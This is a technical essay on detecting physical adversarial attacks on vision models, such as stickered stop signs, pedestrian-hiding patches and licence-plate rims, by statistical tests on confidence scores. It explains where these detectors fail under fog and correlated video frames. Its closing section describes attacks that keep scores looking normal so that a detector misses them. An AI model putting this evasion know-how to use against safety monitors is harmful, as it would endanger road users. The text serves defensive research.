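The theorem's weakest assumption is that errors on different frames are independent. For clean stop signs on LISA-CNN, VisionGuard was right on 87.4% of single frames. If its errors had been independent, a vote with T = 10 would have been right more than 99% of the time, but it was right only 88.6% of the time. VisionGuard must have been wrong for long stretches of some videos and right for nearly all of others.

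This isn't surprising, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. If they were exactly identical, the vote would be no more accurate than one frame. As a rough guide, the correction for effective sample size implies that if the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.9, 19 correlated frames provide as much information as one independent frame. The 80.5 frames needed at p = 0.6 then become about 1,530, or 51 seconds of video, and the 9.4 frames needed at p = 0.9 become about 180, or six seconds. The videos lasted 12 seconds, which is long enough for the second case but not the first.

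Kaur and colleagues show that the vote's error rate tends to zero as the window grows, provided the errors are independent. But some errors last as long as the sign is in view. If VisionGuard raises a false alarm because a sign is faded, it will probably do so in every frame, and a longer window will not correct it.

Clustered errors also matter for safety. A car can usually cope with 30 missed frames scattered over a minute, but at 30 frames per second, 30 misses in a row mean it fails to detect a pedestrian for a full second. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* scores printed patches by the longest run of frames in which the object detector misses a pedestrian.

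An attack may also work during only part of an approach. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car drove towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away, and the sign fooled the car's object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A vote over the whole approach could miss such an attack because it has no effect in many of the frames. A short window avoids this problem, but a brief run of errors can more easily change the result. The distance the car travels during the window also matters. At 30 frames per second, a window of 30 frames lasts one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

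Voting also discards information. On LISA-CNN, VisionGuard's threshold is 0.43, so a frame with a divergence of 0.44 counts as much as one with a divergence of 5. Ten frames just below the threshold produce no votes, even if clean signs almost never have divergences that high. A test on the whole batch can use the actual divergences.

### Permutation tests, step by step

A batch test compares a set of clean measurements with a set of suspect ones. It needs a threshold for how different the two sets may be, and a permutation test calculates one from the data:

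1. Choose a statistic, such as the Wasserstein distance, and calculate it for the clean and suspect sets.
2. Put all the measurements into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two new sets of the original sizes.
4. Calculate the statistic for the new sets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one, and calculate the p-value.

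If R is the number of shuffles and B is the count from step 6, then

p = (1 + B) / (1 + R)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the original arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original value, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013, and a test at the 5% level flags the batch.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "clean" and "suspect" are arbitrary, and the original arrangement should look like any other shuffle. The test works for any statistic and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, very small batches can't produce a significant result. There are only 20 ways to divide six scores into two sets of three. Even if every suspect score is below every clean one, the reverse arrangement has an equally large difference in means, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. With four scores in each set, the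 same separation gives p = 2/70, or 0.029.

Shuffling single frames of a video makes a permutation test unreliable when the scores drift slowly. Suppose one clean recording happens to have mostly high scores and another has mostly low ones. Shuffling mixes the high and low scores evenly between the two sets, so the shuffled sets look much more alike than the real recordings. The test then reports a difference that is due only to drift.

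Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured how often a permutation test raises false alarms when the values within a sample depend on one another. They compared pairs of samples from the same distribution, so every reported difference was a false alarm. At the 5% level, the test raised false alarms in 4.0% of trials when the values within each sample were independent, 52.8% when one sample came from a chain in which each value depended on the last, and 68.0% when both did. On artificial sounds, the rate was at least 96.5%.

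Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, keeps the measurements in order. It multiplies each one's contribution to the statistic by a random number W that changes slowly over time:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) × Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) × εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh random noise and l sets how slowly W changes. With l = 20, the value used in these experiments, consecutive multipliers have a correlation of 0.95. Neighbouring frames get similar multipliers, so runs of similar scores stay together. Repeating the calculation with new multipliers shows how large the statistic becomes when there is no real difference.

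The best version of the wild bootstrap lowered the false-alarm rates for the two chain comparisons to 5.2% and 6.0%. On the sounds, the rate was still between 11.4% and 14.5%, more than twice the intended level. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) reports the same pattern for a related test on artificial series, where shuffling produced more false alarms as the correlation increased, while the wild bootstrap kept the rate within the 5% limit.

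A simpler option is to shuffle whole recordings instead of frames. Suppose an attack detector has 19 clean recordings of drives toward a sign and one suspect recording, all covering the same distances in similar light. It can calculate how much the confidence scores in each recording differ from those in the other 19. If the suspect recording differs most, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Correlation between frames within a recording doesn't invalidate this test, but the tester needs 19 clean recordings to reach even p = 0.05.

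### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on every class score

A classifier gives each image a score for every class, and an attack may change the scores of classes other than the top one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on each class score and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10 classes and a significance level of 0.05, this method detects a shift if at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

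For LISA-CNN's 17 classes, the limit would be 0.0029. If an attack completely separated the scores for one class, six independent frames in each set would meet that limit, compared with four for a single test at the 5% level. The correction therefore requires few extra frames to detect a strong attack, but more to detect a subtle one.

Rabanser and colleagues changed images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs in ten ways. One was a digital attack, the fast gradient sign method, and the others included noise, rotation and removing images of one class. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a batch. These are the shares of cases in which a test reported a difference:

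| Images in the batch | All changes, class scores | All changes, labels only | Digital attack, class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 13% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 90% |

The labels column shows results for a test that compares only how often each class is predicted. This test did worse than testing the scores at every batch size, which is direct evidence that some changes are detectable in the scores but not in the labels. KS tests on the class scores also did better overall than tests on pixels or on several compressed versions of the images.

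The detection rates for small batches are low, partly because many batches contained few altered images. With batches of 100 images, the KS tests on class scores detected 64% of changes that affected every image and 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. An attacked sign is closer to the case where every image is affected, since the stickers appear in every frame.

The tests also detected changes that weren't attacks. With 100 images, they detected moderate rotations, shifts and zooms in 67% of cases, more often than they detected the attack. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects taken from one range of angles with photographs taken from the opposite range. The tests detected a clear difference, although the classifier was still accurate.

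Rabanser and colleagues don't present the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. They also leave open how to handle the strong correlation between adjacent moments in a data stream, which is the main difficulty with video.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Running one test per class ignores how the scores move together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors in a single test. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two measurements are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, shown here for single scores:

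k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

It is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. If x and x′ are two different clean measurements and y and y′ two different suspect ones, then

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

If the two sets have the same distribution, clean measurements are on average as similar to suspect ones as to each other, so the result is close to zero. A permutation test or a wild bootstrap gives the threshold.

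Early attempts to detect attacked images with MMD failed. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced this to three problems. The Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels, which a faint attack barely changes. Nobody had tuned the kernel's width to make the test sensitive. The shuffling was valid only for independent images, but an attacker may make several attacked images from one original. Gao and colleagues compared the outputs of a late layer of the classifier instead of pixels, tuned the kernel, and replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap. With these changes, MMD could detect attacks on small colour photographs.

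The third problem is familiar from video. Several attacked copies of one photograph resemble several frames of one stickered sign.

### USAD and the spread of a batch

MMD is more sensitive to a shift than to a wider spread, even though attacks often change the spread. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, therefore introduced a statistic for spread alone, called variance discrepancy. For a set Z of n measurements, they define

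V(Z) = average of k(z, z) − average of k(z, z′)

where the second average covers all pairs of different measurements in the set. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so V is small when the measurements are close together and approaches 1 when they are far apart. The variance discrepancy between a clean set X and a suspect set Y is

VD = (V(X) − V(Y))²

We can compare the two statistics on the stop-sign scores used earlier, where the clean scores run from 0.91 to 0.95. With σ = 0.05, the results are:

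| Suspect scores | Change from the clean scores | MMD² | VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99 | Same mean, wider spread | 0.002 | 0.147 |
| 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | Lower mean, same spread | 0.610 | 0 |

MMD almost completely misses the wider spread, and VD completely misses the shift. An attack detector for confidence scores would need both statistics, or a single one that detects both changes.

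USAD combines VD with a second statistic, which measures how stable the classifier's response to each image is. To compute it, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and records how the outputs of a late layer vary together. It then uses the MMD formula to compare these patterns between the clean and suspect sets. Before combining the two statistics, USAD measures how much each varies on clean data and how much they overlap, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice. A permutation test sets the threshold.

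Zhou and colleagues tested USAD mainly on digital attacks. On small colour photographs, with changes of at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, USAD and VD alone each detected essentially every batch of 10 attacked images at a 5% significance level. The stability statistic detected 48.6% of these batches, and the method from Gao and colleagues detected 29.2%, which rose to 83.2% with 50 images per batch. USAD detected fainter attacks less often, catching about 80% of batches of 50 when the limit was one brightness level.

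They also mixed clean images into the suspect batches. These are the shares of batches of 50 that each method flagged:

| Attacked images in the batch | VD | USAD | Gao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 34.4% |
| 40% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 77.8% | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

VD did better alone than in combination when few images were attacked, so adding a second statistic can weaken a test. Larger batches help, but only to some extent. Against a stronger attack on 10% of the images, USAD's detection rate rose from 65.0% with 50 images to 96.1% with 1,000. When only 1% of the images were attacked, the rate stayed below 10% at every batch size. As a rule, if the share of attacked images halves, it takes about four times as many images, counting both the clean and the suspect set, to detect the attack equally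 well. This matters for a printed sign that fools the model at only a few distances, because most frames of the approach may look normal.

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a camera recording, using 65 videos of people applying eye make-up or doing archery. They attacked the videos digitally and compared 40-frame clips from the clean and attacked versions. They detected the attack in 53 of the 65 videos (81.5%), with no false alarms on pairs of clean clips. The lack of false alarms is surprising, because shuffling correlated frames usually causes too many. It may depend on how they paired the clean clips, and they don't give the number of pairs. Even with 65 pairs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5%.

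USAD uses the outputs of a layer inside the classifier, not its confidence scores, so a company that runs its own model can use it but a tester who sees only the final scores can't. Zhou and colleagues leave a version that uses only labels or confidence scores to future work.

The results may also not apply to physical attacks. In most of the tests, each batch contained many different photographs, and the attack altered each one separately. Frames of a stickered stop sign all show the same sign and stickers, so their features probably vary much less. Even an unattacked sign's features would have an unusually narrow spread compared with those of clean photographs of many different signs, and VD would flag it. The clean set therefore has to show the same kind of sign over the same approach. USAD can also respond to harmless changes.

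In *Detecting Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks with Object Detectors*, Washington and Caldwell propose a more direct test that would track confidence distributions and unstable bounding boxes on clean and patched objects, but their abstract gives no detection rates.

### Comparing each frame with an earlier one

An attack detector can also compare a video with its own earlier frames instead of a stored baseline. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, which compares the output of the object detector YOLOv5s with its output half a second earlier. Objects on a road rarely vanish that quickly, so a large change suggests that a patch has come into view. The mean squared difference between the two outputs averaged 25.5 for clean frames and 46.9 when the later frame had a patch. On 100 dashcam videos and patched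 copies of them, ADAV detected 95% of frames with a large patch and 52% of those with a small one. In the test with large patches, 83% of the frames it flagged had a patch. Together with the reported accuracy of 88%, this implies that ADAV flagged about 19% of clean frames, or nearly six per second in clean video at 30 frames per second. Mu accepts some false alarms because ADAV's next step, which looks for the patch and masks it, often leaves a clean frame unchanged.

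Mu added the patches to the videos digitally, and each one appeared suddenly after at least a second of clean footage. A real patch on a sign usually starts as a few pixels in the distance and grows, so the change over any half second could be small, and ADAV might treat the early patched frames as clean and use them as its new reference. ADAV also assumes that the first half second of video is clean. A baseline distribution recorded in advance avoids both problems, but it has to match the current conditions, whereas a frame from half a second ago nearly always does.

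The consistency check that caught the printed stop sign at 25 and 20 metres also avoids the problem of a slowly growing patch, by comparing two models on the same frame. The attacker had optimised the sign to fool the object detector, but a segmentation model in the same car still found it, and the disagreement revealed the attack. The check needs neither a window of frames nor a clean reference from earlier in the drive, but it would miss a pattern that fools both models in the same way.

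## Telling an attack from fog, darkness or an unfamiliar scene

A two-sample test can show that an object's confidence scores have shifted from its baseline distribution, but fog, darkness or a dirty lens can shift them just as an adversarial patch can. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that any harmless change affecting the same statistics can also set off USAD's alarm.

### How fog turns a 5% false-alarm rate into 63%

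Suppose a clean stop sign's scores in daylight are roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A tester who will accept a 5% false-alarm rate sets the threshold at the 5th percentile:

0.92 − 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.87065, or about 0.871

Fog then lowers the mean to 0.85 and doubles the standard deviation to 0.06. The threshold is now above the average clean score, by this many standard deviations:

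(0.87065 − 0.85) / 0.06 = 0.344

About 63% of a bell-shaped distribution lies below that point, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 63% even though nobody has touched the sign.

Collecting more frames makes false alarms in fog more likely. A majority vote over three independent frames would flag the clean sign about 70% of the time. A permutation test on a long foggy recording would flag it almost every time, and the test would be working correctly, because the scores in fog do differ from those in daylight.

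If a sticker gave a sign in daylight the same mean score of 0.85 and the same spread as fog does, no statistic calculated from these scores could distinguish the sticker from the fog. The attack detector would need other information, such as the weather, the scores of nearby objects or the output of a second model.

### Confident scores in an unfamiliar scene

The opposite failure occurs when a model gives high confidence scores to things that were not in its training data. Suppose a car enters a region with unfamiliar road signs, and the model mislabels half of them with scores averaging 0.93, again with a standard deviation of 0.03. Only 2.4% of the scores fall below 0.871, so the attack detector raises fewer alarms than it did on familiar signs in daylight.

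Nobody has attacked these signs, so raising no alarm is technically correct. However, a tester may mistake the normal-looking scores for evidence that the baseline still applies. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes this kind of overconfidence on shifted data as common and dangerous.

Better calibration would help show when a model has become unreliable, but it would not prevent false alarms. When fog makes a calibrated model less accurate, its scores should fall, and that fall causes the false alarms. If the scores stay high instead, there are fewer false alarms but no warning that the model has become unreliable.

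### Calibration in real bad weather

Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which compared many methods on increasingly corrupted images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night.

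They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the model's detections into ranges by confidence score and compares the average score in each range with the share of detections that were correct:

ECE = Σ over ranges m of (n_m / N) × | share correct in m − average score in m |

Here n_m is the number of detections in range m, and N is the total. If 60 detections average 0.90 in confidence and 80% are correct, and the other 40 average 0.40 and 35% are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

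| Object detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The other two YOLO models had similarly low errors. Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based object detector, were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in every other condition. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, but DETR was almost certainly overconfident, since only 6% to 35% of its detections at night were correct, depending on the class.

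YOLOv8m's mean average precision fell by 53% at night, despite its low ECE. The share of pedestrians it found dropped from 54% to 32%, while the share of its pedestrian detections that were correct rose from 74% to 78%. ECE covers only the objects that a model reports, so missed pedestrians don't affect it. An attack detector that treats missing objects as a sign of a hiding attack would raise many false alarms at night, even with this well-calibrated model.

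The clear and bad-weather photographs come from different datasets, so different streets and cameras may account for part of the change. The fog set also has few examples of some classes, with only 23 buses.

Several new training methods aim to keep models calibrated under distribution shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption on two sets of small colour photographs. The 2025 frequency-aware method filters out fine detail during training, on the theory that distribution shift mainly changes that detail, and reduced a related measure of calibration error by 40% on one dataset. Neither result shows whether the new scores would improve an attack detector.

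### Do patches and bad weather leave different traces?

An attack might still be recognisable from how the scores change as a car approaches. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), in which Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph. They ran five object detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) on the camera images. At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five models' scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero.

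An approach counted as safe if the mean score reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, roughly its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed there. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of occlusion, from none to high. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects. Even with no occlusion, YOLOv8's mean score fell as the fog thickened.

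A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, poles, pedestrians, graffiti and adversarial patches. These are seven of the cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail:

| Sign and conditions | Mean score at 25.55 m | How the mean score changed | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly in front, clear day | about 0 | Late rise | about 13 m |
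| Ambulance partly in front, rain at night | about 0 | Rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55, rose again | about 12.5 m |
| Ambulance partly in front, rain and fog at night | about 0 | Late rise | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly in front, heavy rain and fog at dusk | 0.70 | Passed 0.75 at 19.55 m, then fell and fluctuated | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 0.65 far away, 0.15 at 31.55 m, 0.70 at 22.55 m, 0.42 at 16.55 m | about 8 m |
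| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | 0.65 far away, 0.20 at 28.55 m, 0.82 at 19.55 m, 0.40 at 16.55 m | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | Late rise | 11–12 m |

On a clear day, the models responded differently to the altered sign and the partly hidden one. They recognised the altered sign fairly well from over 40 metres away, probably because the alteration was too small to matter at that distance. As the car came closer, they lost the sign, recovered it and then lost it again. The ambulance that partly hid the other sign only delayed recognition.

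In fog, this difference disappeared. The altered sign's mean score stayed near zero until it rose at 11 to 12 metres, as it did for the sign behind an ambulance in rain and fog. The tree in heavy rain caused the opposite confusion, since its scores rose and fell much like those of the altered sign on a clear day.

The spread across the five models isn't enough to identify an attack either. When the altered sign's mean fell to 0.15 on a clear day, the spread narrowed because the models all gave low confidence scores for a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues also found very little spread in a real drive at 25 mph, with a person standing in front of an ordinary stop sign. The mean stayed at about zero until the car was within 19 metres. A sudden loss of confidence at close range can also occur without an attack. In another real drive, at 10 mph, a person in front of the sign made the mean drop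 from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before it recovered.

A wide spread is also hard to interpret because of the cut-off at 0.20. If two models give the sign a score of 0.90 and the other three score below the cut-off and count as 0, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.44. This spread mostly reflects how many models detected the sign. It also differs from the spread in a baseline distribution because it comes from several models, while the baseline comes from one model's scores over many frames.

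None of the detailed cases shows a plain, unobstructed sign in bad weather, so they can't separate the effect of weather from that of a tree or an ambulance. Vassilev and colleagues say only that the altered sign has a different contrast, texture and colour, so it is unclear whether it carried a computed adversarial pattern. They acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified. In the glare scenario, for example, the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun would cause no glare. They aimed to measure the models' sensitivity, not to build an attack detector, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate for attacks.

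Weather can also make an attack stronger. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches designed for physical use against cameras mounted on street infrastructure, using 3,600 images per patch in five kinds of weather. The patches hid pedestrians most often on clear nights and in foggy rain, with a success rate of up to 79%. They reduced average precision to 23–27% in those conditions, compared with about 46% in sunshine. Attacks may therefore be strongest when clean scores are least reliable.

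### Harmless shifts in tests of attack detectors

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD's two statistics on a harmless change of dataset. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then used clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same kinds of object. For comparison, they digitally attacked CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels. Each test compared 50 images with 100 clean reference images.

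At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the spread statistic flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches and the stability statistic flagged 7.77%. Both flagged every attacked batch. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches set off an alarm, the spread statistic still detected 99.9% of the attacks and the stability statistic detected 99.6%.

This result supports a different kind of test, one for whether two distributions differ by more than an acceptable amount. The test works here because the harmless shift is small and the attack has a large effect on the statistics. The difference between the effects of fog and an attack may be smaller. In the stop-sign example, the Wasserstein distance between the daylight and foggy scores is about 0.07. A tolerance of that size would prevent a false alarm from the fog, but the test would also miss a daylight attack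 that moved the scores by 0.05, and some patches in the vase experiment moved them by less than that.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) argues that its attack detector, designed for digital attacks, doesn't mistake natural corruption for an attack. The supporting table gives an accuracy of 96.4% with random Gaussian noise. This is weak evidence about fog or snow, because noise changes each pixel independently, whereas fog lowers contrast across whole regions.

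Another option is to give the attack detector a separate category for accidental changes. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) tries to separate deliberate changes to an image from accidental ones. It notes that almost all the techniques it reviews sort images only into attacked and unattacked, so a harmless blur has to go into one of those two groups.

### Matching the baseline to the weather

The most direct remedy is to record clean scores in fog and use them to judge foggy scenes. In the worked example, the 5th percentile of these scores is 0.85 − 1.645 × 0.06 = 0.751, and using it as the threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%.

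The lower threshold used in fog makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose an attack lowers the scores by 0.12 in any weather and leaves their spread unchanged. In daylight, the threshold of 0.871 detects 99% of attacked frames. In fog, the threshold of 0.751 detects only 64%, because the clean scores vary more.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested matched thresholds for ordinary object detection. They wanted YOLOv8x to miss at most 20% of the objects in each kind of weather, and used a method called conformal risk control to choose the reporting threshold. For n calibration images, it takes the highest threshold that satisfies

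(n / (n + 1)) × average share of objects missed + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The added terms make the rule stricter when there are few calibration images. With 128 images, the threshold can miss up to 19.4% of the objects in the calibration set. With nine images, it can miss only 11.1%, and with three, no threshold qualifies.

On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, a separate threshold for each condition kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4%. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On another dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought this back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

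These results show that matching can keep an error rate under control, but the trade-off can be severe. Taylor and colleagues used no attacks, and their false boxes are not false alarms from an attack detector. The vase experiment matched printed patches with clean recordings by bulb and distance, but not by weather.

Matching also takes a lot of recording. The NIST study used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, which make 243 combinations even with the distance and camera fixed. Shuffling whole recordings requires at least 19 independent clean recordings per combination to reach a p-value of 0.05, so a tester would need at least 4,617 recordings of one type of sign.

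### Estimating the weather separately

A matched baseline is useful only if the attack detector can select the right one. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera images, but their estimators failed to isolate fog. Information from sources other than the camera may be more reliable. For example, the detector can calculate the height of the sun from the time and a satellite position, and a rain sensor doesn't depend on what a sign looks like.

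A wrong weather estimate can do more harm than no estimate. If the attack detector uses the daylight threshold in fog, the false-alarm rate is 63%, as before. If it uses the fog threshold in daylight, it detects only about 5% of frames with the attack that lowers scores by 0.12, instead of 99%. An attacker who could make the weather estimator classify a clear scene as foggy would not need to disguise the attack itself, so the estimate should not come from the same part of the image as the suspicious object.

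### Comparing with other objects or another model

Fog usually affects the whole scene, whereas a sticker on a sign mainly affects the sign. The attack detector could therefore subtract the change in a nearby object's score from the change in the sign's:

difference = (sign now − sign's baseline) − (neighbour now − neighbour's baseline)

Suppose fog lowers the sign's score from 0.92 to 0.85 and a parked car's from 0.90 to 0.84. The sign's change minus the car's is −0.07 − (−0.06) = −0.01, which is hardly suspicious. If the sign's score falls by the same amount on a clear day while the car's stays at 0.90, the difference is −0.07, which is more suspicious.

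Comparing an object's confidence score with a neighbour's assumes that weather affects both objects about equally, which is often false. For YOLOv8m, Mahin and colleagues found that average precision in rain fell by 6% for cars but by 52% for buses. At night, it fell by 22% for cars and 87% for trucks. These figures measure accuracy, not confidence, but they suggest using neighbours of the same class at a similar distance. Such neighbours may not exist, since a road may have only one stop sign in view.

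Comparing the sign's score with that of a well-chosen neighbouring object can only show that the cause is local. Mud on the sign or a person standing in front of it would also produce a large difference. A patch that suppresses detections across the whole image could lower the neighbouring object's score too.

A second model can provide a reference even if there is no suitable neighbour. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, which reports the drive towards a printed adversarial stop sign, measures how well an object detector and a segmentation model agree. Two detections match if both models find the same class in the same place. If the object detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 8 and 6 of them match, the matched shares are 0.60 for the detector and 0.75 for the segmentation model. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, 0.67.

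For one pair of models on street scenes, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 after a digital attack on the object detector. Both models receive the same foggy image, so a loss of visibility alone may not make them disagree. But they might stop detecting a faint object at different distances, which would also lower the score. This remedy is one of the few that have been tested physically, but the test used a single printed sign, which can't show how often fog would cause a false alarm.

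VisionGuard's reference also comes from the same moment, because it is an altered copy of the same frame. Kaur and colleagues shot their videos of stickered signs in daytime, so the videos don't show how VisionGuard would perform in fog or darkness.

### Recalibration

Recalibration converts a model's confidence scores so that they match how often the model is right. Applying the same conversion to every image doesn't help a KS test if the conversion keeps the scores in order, because the KS statistic doesn't change. A threshold converted in the same way also flags the same frames as before.

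To correct for fog, the conversion has to differ between fog and daylight. For example, the attack detector could subtract 0.85 from each score and divide by 0.06 in fog, but subtract 0.92 and divide by 0.03 in daylight. This is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each condition, so it needs the same clean recordings and reliable estimate of the weather.

A correction that works on one dataset may also fail on another. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that each of YOLOv8x's boxes contained a real object. This second model was very well calibrated on new images from the dataset used for training. But in a different set of foggy photographs, about 17% of the boxes it gave a probability near 9% contained real objects. Its estimates were too low, so fog doesn't always cause overconfidence.

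*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests recalibration under fog, snow and changes in brightness on 3D object detectors, which estimate an object's position and size in space. It measures how accurate the reported uncertainty is, not whether physical attacks can be detected.

### Conformal monitoring

Conformal methods start by ranking a new measurement among clean ones. If only 2 of 99 clean measurements are stranger than the new one, it gets a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03. This p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if the measurements are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather breaks this assumption because it changes slowly and affects many frames in a row.

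Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, introduced a method that tries to adapt to mild shifts. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing unexpected has happened. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each p-value multiplies it by

1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and 12 of these in a row raise it above 100. If the assumption is true, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

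When a second test finds that the inputs have changed, WATCH starts giving more weight to clean measurements that resemble the new inputs. Prinster and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness. When fewer than half of the images had the mildest change, only the standard method raised an alarm. WATCH also raised no alarm when 60% of the images had a moderate change, but it did when 70% had a severe change.

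This kind of adaptation could reduce false alarms as daylight fades, but WATCH needs the true label of each new image, which a car on the road doesn't have. The brightness experiments also didn't involve attacks.

WATCH can also help diagnose the cause of an alarm by distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to their true labels. Fog and stickers both change the image of a stop sign without changing its true label, so the diagnosis would put them in the same category. If an attack changed the images only mildly, WATCH might adapt to it as it does to a change in brightness.

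## Attacks that keep confidence scores looking normal

An attack detector that compares confidence scores can catch only attacks that change them. Fog can change the scores for a sign that nobody has touched, while some attacks make a vision system fail with little change in its scores. In these attacks, the scores may stay stable as a side effect of how the attack works, or because the attacker intended it. The latter is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the detector.

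### Two printed rims for a licence plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked fast-alpr, an open-source licence-plate reader that finds the plate with a version of YOLOv9 and reads the characters with a second model. They printed two posters, each of which sits behind the plate and shows as a patterned rim around it without covering any text. They designed the disruption rim to make the software misread or miss the plate, and the impersonation rim to make it output a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters.

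They photographed the car with each rim and with neither, at distances of up to 50 feet. These are the average changes from the clean plate:

| | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence that a plate is present | −17.8% | −3.2% |
| Correct reads | −49.2% | −39.8% |

With the impersonation rim on the car, the software read its plate as the chosen one in 13.8% of cases. The rim reduced correct reads by two-fifths but barely lowered confidence, probably because the score comes from the model that finds the plate, while the damage happens in the model that reads it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's objective for both rims rewarded lower confidence, so an attacker who wanted normal scores could presumably keep the drop below 3.2%.

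Suppose the clean plate's scores were like those of the stop sign in daylight, with a mean of 0.92, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.871. A 17.8% drop would lower the mean to 0.756, and the attack detector would flag nearly every frame. A 3.2% drop would lower the mean to 0.891, and the detector would flag about 25% of frames, compared with 5% of clean frames. The KS statistic for the smaller drop would be about 0.38, which is significant with roughly 26 independent frames per recording. More frames would therefore reveal the impersonation rim, but fog shifted the stop sign's mean by more than twice as much as this 3.2% drop.

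This calculation assumes that every score falls by the same amount. In part of their analysis, Kalidasu and Ganapathy gave missed plates a score of zero. If they did so here too, a few missed plates among otherwise normal scores could account for the whole 3.2%.

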